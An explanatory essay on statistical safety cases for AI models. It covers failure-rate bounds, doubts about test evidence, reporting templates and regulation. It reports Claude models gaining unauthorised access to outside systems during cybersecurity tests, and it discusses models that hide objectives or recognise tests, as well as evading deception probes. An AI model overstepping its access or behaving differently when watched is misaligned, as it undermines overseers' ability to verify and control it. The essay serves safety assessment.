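Miles driven by an older version can still count as partial evidence if the assessor has reason to believe that the new version is no worse. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who is 99% confident that the new version is no worse needs another 19 million miles, and one who is 80% confident needs about 170 million. The last figure exceeds 69 million because the assessor had 90% prior confidence in the old version's safety but is only 80% confident that the new one is no worse.

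### Why driving is easier to assess

A general-purpose language model has no unit of exposure as useful as the mile. A developer can count messages, but one message may be a greeting and the next a request for medical advice. The risk per mile varies too, as the figures for San Francisco show, but governments record how far people drive in each area, so researchers can adjust for some of the variation.

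A crash usually leaves evidence, such as a damaged car, a police report or an insurance claim. Someone harmed by following a chatbot's bad medical advice may never learn that the advice was the cause, and the developer may never hear about the harm. Billions of uses of a language model could therefore provide less evidence about serious harm than Waymo's 271 million miles of driving.

Comparison with human drivers gives automated driving a threshold that people already understand, based on billions of miles of the same activity. Nobody has a comparable record of how often human advisers would give harmful answers to the full range of requests that a chatbot receives.

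Driving has these advantages only where companies publish enough data. US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo has released enough mileage data for Teoh and colleagues to calculate a crash rate. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), IIHS president David Harkey says the present system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Jang includes other companies by comparing types of crash, and finds that single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. But a company's cars could have that mix of crashes and still crash more often per mile than human drivers do.

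## What a failure-rate bound contributes to a safety case

If the developer runs 2,995 tests instead of 520 and finds no failures, the result supports a failure rate below 0.001 at 95% confidence. That bound is one premise in the safety case, and an uncertain one, so it doesn't show on its own that the system is safe enough to release. The safety case also has to establish that the tests were sound, that people will use the system much as the tests assumed, and that a failure rate of one in a thousand is tolerable given the harm each failure does.

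### How doubt adds to the failure rate

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out what limited confidence in a failure rate implies about the next use of a system. Suppose an expert believes with probability 1 − x that the failure rate is at most y, and won't commit to anything more. The probability that the next use fails is the average of all possible failure rates, weighted by the expert's beliefs. That average is highest if the system fails at exactly y when the expert is right and fails every time when the expert is wrong. It then equals

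(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

If an expert is 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.001, the worst-case probability that the next use fails is 0.051, about 51 times the claimed rate. Nearly all of this comes from the 5% doubt, so lowering the claimed rate to one in a million at the same confidence would only reduce it to 0.05. To guarantee that the next use fails with a probability of at most 0.001, the expert would need 99.91% confidence in a rate of 0.0001.

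The figure of 0.051 is the worst case for a reader who is told only "95% confident that the rate is below 0.001". An auditor who started with a uniform prior and saw 2,994 clean tests could truthfully say the same but would expect a failure rate of only 1 in 2,996. If the auditor also publishes the number of tests, the reader can rule out a system that always fails.

Bishop and colleagues also calculate the worst case after clean tests. Under the worst prior, the failure rate is still y with probability 1 − x, but the remaining probability x is now on a rate low enough that the system had a fair chance of passing. The table applies their method to the auditor's 520 clean tests.

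| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most 0.001 | Highest probability that the next use fails, before testing | After 520 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.31% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.15% |
| 95% | 5.1% | 0.104% |
| 99% | 1.1% | 0.101% |

The confidence in the first column has to come from something other than the 520 tests, or the auditor would count those tests twice. It is also a degree of belief, so the auditor can't take it directly from a classical 95% bound.

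Clean tests reduce the doubt this quickly only if the scorer recognises every failure and the tests represent real use, as Bishop and colleagues assume. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the scorer misses every failure. More clean results would not reduce that doubt, and the worst-case probability of failure would stay at about 5% or higher. Checking the scorer on known failures would then strengthen the safety case more than running another 10,000 tests.

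### Several safeguards with a common weakness

Bishop and colleagues drew on the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. Its software-based protection system was originally meant to fail on no more than one in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough for the software, partly because a stronger claim was possible for the simpler hardware system that backed it up.

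Regulators accepted the lower figure based on the production process and an extensive analysis of the code. Statistical testing after licensing supported the figure with high confidence. The numerical requirement had revealed where the argument fell short, and the rest of the safety case showed how to fill the gap.

A developer can pair a language model with a filter in the same way. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to at most one request in 1,000, and the filter misses at most one harmful answer in 100. Multiplying these rates shows that a harmful answer gets past the filter on at most one request in 100,000, provided the filter works as well on this model's harmful answers as on those it was tested on.

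Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each rate. If the two doubts are unrelated, the worst-case probability that a harmful answer reaches the user is about 0.3%. If one mistake, such as using the same faulty scorer in both tests, could invalidate both rates, the worst case rises to 5% and the filter adds almost nothing to the guarantee.

Separate lines of evidence can overlap in the same way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. It supports this with four narrower claims, each of which calls such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They concern earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models and the results of an alignment assessment.

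Four moderate arguments may together make a strong one, depending on how much they overlap. For example, an assessor might start with a 20% probability of hidden misalignment and find two pieces of evidence, each four times as likely if there is no hidden misalignment as if there is. The probability falls to 1.5% if the two pieces are independent, but only to 5.9% if the second repeats the first.

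### A score of 0.18 against a limit of 0.25

Some safety arguments leave out uncertainty. To illustrate statistical reasoning, Lee and colleagues describe an organisation that sets a limit of 0.25 on a system's risk score. Testing and field data give an estimated score of 0.18, so the organisation accepts the system. The example gives no sample size or interval for this estimate.

If the score were the share of tests that failed, a system with 18 failures in 100 tests would not pass, because the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 25.5%, which is above the limit. A system with 27 failures in 150 tests has the same observed rate, but its upper bound is about 24%, so it would pass. Both bounds are valid only if the tests are independent, correctly scored and representative of real use.

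If a score combines several measures, the organisation also has to fix the weights before seeing the results, estimate the uncertainty in each measure, and allow for errors that affect several measures at once. Lee and colleagues ask for much of this in their template for threshold arguments, including a formula declared in advance and an analysis of correlations, but their short example doesn't follow the template.

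Their case study has a similar problem. A government pilot replaced one of two human reviewers of supplier bids with an AI model. In 200 synthetic cases, the AI-human pairs were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for the human pairs. Lee and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that the AI-human inconsistency rate is below a limit of 5%.

A simple count of inconsistent cases would not support that conclusion. Five cases in 200 give an upper bound of 5.2%, and six give 5.8%. Since 2.8% of 200 is not a whole number, the researchers may have averaged a finer measure with a narrower interval, but readers would need to see that interval.

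The claim that the AI-human pairs are no worse than the human pairs depends on the difference between the two rates, not on the 2.8% alone. If both figures were simple counts from separate samples, then at the same confidence level the AI-human rate could be up to 2.6 percentage points higher than the human rate. Both kinds of pair assessed the same cases, so matching their results case by case might give a tighter limit.

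### Arguing against each doubt

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) want safety cases to state such doubts explicitly. They distinguish how safe the system is judged to be from how confident people can be in that judgement. They call a specific doubt about any part of the argument a defeater. The developer has to refute every defeater with further argument and evidence, or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

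They also distinguish what a test measured from the useful claim someone draws from it. The auditor found that a scorer flagged none of 520 benchmark answers, and the useful claim is that fewer than one in a thousand requests from real users will get a harmful answer. The table lists some of the premises that connect the two and the doubts that could defeat them.

| Premise | Possible defeater | Evidence that could answer it |
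|---|---|---|
| The scorer recognises failures | It counts unreadable answers as safe | Its results on known failures |
| The tests are independent | The prompts come from a few templates | An analysis by prompt family |
| The prompts resemble real requests | Users ask in languages that the test left out | A comparison with real requests |
| The system behaves the same in use | It recognises tests | Monitoring after release |
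| The scoring rule covers the harms that matter | Nobody considered one kind of harm | A systematic search for hazards |
| The failure rate is tolerable | Heavy use produces too many failures | Estimates of use and of harm per failure |

Running more tests of the same kind can't resolve the doubt about overlooked harms, because a system can meet a bound on its failure rate and still cause a harm that the scoring rule doesn't count. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this kind of mistake especially important. They say that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that software met its safety requirements. The accidents they describe came from earlier mistakes, such as missing a hazard when setting the requirements. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not dealt properly with the possibility that a single sensor would fail.

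A run of 520 tests without a failure is good evidence for a failure rate below 1% on similar prompts. Bloomfield and Rushby say that random testing and red-teaming give "very low confidence" in systems whose workings nobody understands, which is too pessimistic for a modest claim like this about the inputs sampled. Their judgement is reasonable for extreme requirements, such as less than one failure in a billion hours, or for inferring performance in real use from benchmark results.

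Their standard for a finished argument is that people cannot imagine any new information that would change their judgement. A developer could come close to meeting this standard too easily by accepting every awkward doubt as a remaining risk, so it works only if someone independent decides which risks are acceptable.

### What developers publish

Outsiders can't examine these doubts without basic information about the tests. Kaur reviewed nine public documents and found only one harm rate with exact counts and no description of how strongly the trials depended on one another.

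Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields for each category of harm, including the trial unit, the numbers of trials and failures, the number of answers per prompt, and the correlation within prompt families. Developers would report an upper bound with and without an adjustment for that correlation, how often the procedure succeeds against models known to be unsafe, and the strongest claim the results support. If a harm is probably too rare for testing to rule out, they would have to say so and identify the other evidence they rely on.

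For the auditor's 520 clean tests, the two upper bounds would be the 0.57% and 1.2% calculated earlier. Both exceed a threshold of 0.001 (0.1%), so the strongest claim would be the bound itself. Kaur describes completing the template as mostly a matter of reporting. That is true of these entries, but measuring success against unsafe models takes extra work.

Exact counts can still mislead if the denominator is unclear. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It found the fourth in transcripts that this search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found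 the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second figure is lower mainly because Anthropic added transcripts of other kinds, not because Claude behaved better. Neither figure is a failure rate for ordinary use. The wider search detected all four known incidents. Even if those four were a random sample, we could only be 95% confident that the search finds at least 47% of such incidents.

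For the most serious risks, developers rely largely on judgement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the independent evaluator METR, examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

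METR has also reviewed Anthropic's arguments about AI that automates research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. For the August report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning, and a threshold can't settle a disagreement if people can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

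### What the rules require

Current rules for the most capable models don't set a maximum failure rate. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. It doesn't set a maximum probability for such an incident. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies power to check their claims.

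Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce those risks, but it gives no numerical limit either. Article 9, which covers high-risk systems such as some used in hiring or medicine, comes closer to doing so by requiring testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. But it does not specify the thresholds or a confidence level, and the high-risk rules do not yet apply.

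In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the larger problem is the kind of claim that rules require evidence for. Behavioural tests can bound the rate of a specified failure or show that a capability is present. They can't show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides its objective during testing produces the same results as one that has none, so even a million clean tests would not severely test that claim.

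Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access such evidence requires and the access independent evaluators have. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, and judged that better access for evaluators could close the gap for Article 55, but that tools now in wide use could not close it for SB 53.

These ratings involve judgement, and the researchers checked the original legal text for only four of the 21 instruments. They acknowledge that a company can comply with a law without proving the underlying safety claim. Readers may mistake compliance with a disclosure law for proof that a model is safe.

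### Thresholds, other evidence and open judgement

One response is to demand more statistics. Kaur wants developers to register their tests and decision rules in advance, report calibrated bounds, use private test sets held by independent bodies, and submit their test designs to outside review.

The best argument for numerical thresholds is that they commit people to a standard before anyone sees the results. A developer can't decide afterwards that a disappointing failure rate is good enough, and a regulator can calculate how often a rule would pass a bad system. People can also see more easily where they disagree when the standard is a number. Bishop and colleagues point out that in the Sizewell case nobody could say exactly how confident the regulator needed to be, and argue that a formal measure of confidence would give the parties a clearer basis for negotiation. A regulator can set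 the required confidence by weighing the consequences of each kind of error, as Kaur proposes.

Seth and Sankarapu accept numerical bounds for well-defined failures. They object to using such bounds for hidden objectives or strategic deception, because a bound describes outputs in the test environment, not the model's internal state. They argue that aviation and medicine can rely on probabilities partly because engineers know more about how their systems fail and physical laws limit what can happen.

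A second response is to use other kinds of evidence for rare harms. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer an argument from design where one is available. For example, a civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. That argument is more convincing than a calculation that such an explosion is improbable. For AI, they recommend simple, well-tested safeguards around the model, because nobody can yet give a comparable argument about the model itself.

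Seth and Sankarapu propose using evidence from inside the model. Developers would train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and then test whether changing particular components alters the behaviour in question. They would also compare the model before and after safety training. In one experiment Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

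These methods have failure rates too. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe that accurate would raise about 100 false alarms for every deceptive answer it caught. Its accuracy on deception that researchers deliberately produced might not carry over to other deception. Seth and Sankarapu recognise that developers could train a model to satisfy the probe, so they want three kinds of evidence. They also want regulators to ask developers to support narrower claims if independent evaluators can't reproduce the results.

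Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for a third response, in which outside evaluators concentrate on producing new evidence before they audit formal safety cases. Cotra thinks that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that the field has no settled way to measure the risk. Cotra also argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and competing companies can learn which safety methods work.

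Cotra's argument is strongest when there are no meaningful trials to count. Nobody can sample a thousand independent attempts by future AI systems to take control of a country, so a stated probability would mostly reflect the judgement of whoever chose it. Publishing the evidence at least lets others examine that judgement, and makes it easier to tell a careful evaluator from one who is too friendly to the company.

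Cotra argues that lasting safety will probably require common technical standards, enforced across the industry and between countries, and that open evidence is a precondition for them. Until those standards exist, a regulator can't determine from published evidence alone when to stop a release. Two experts can read the same results and disagree about whether to proceed, so the regulator still has to decide who has the burden of proof.
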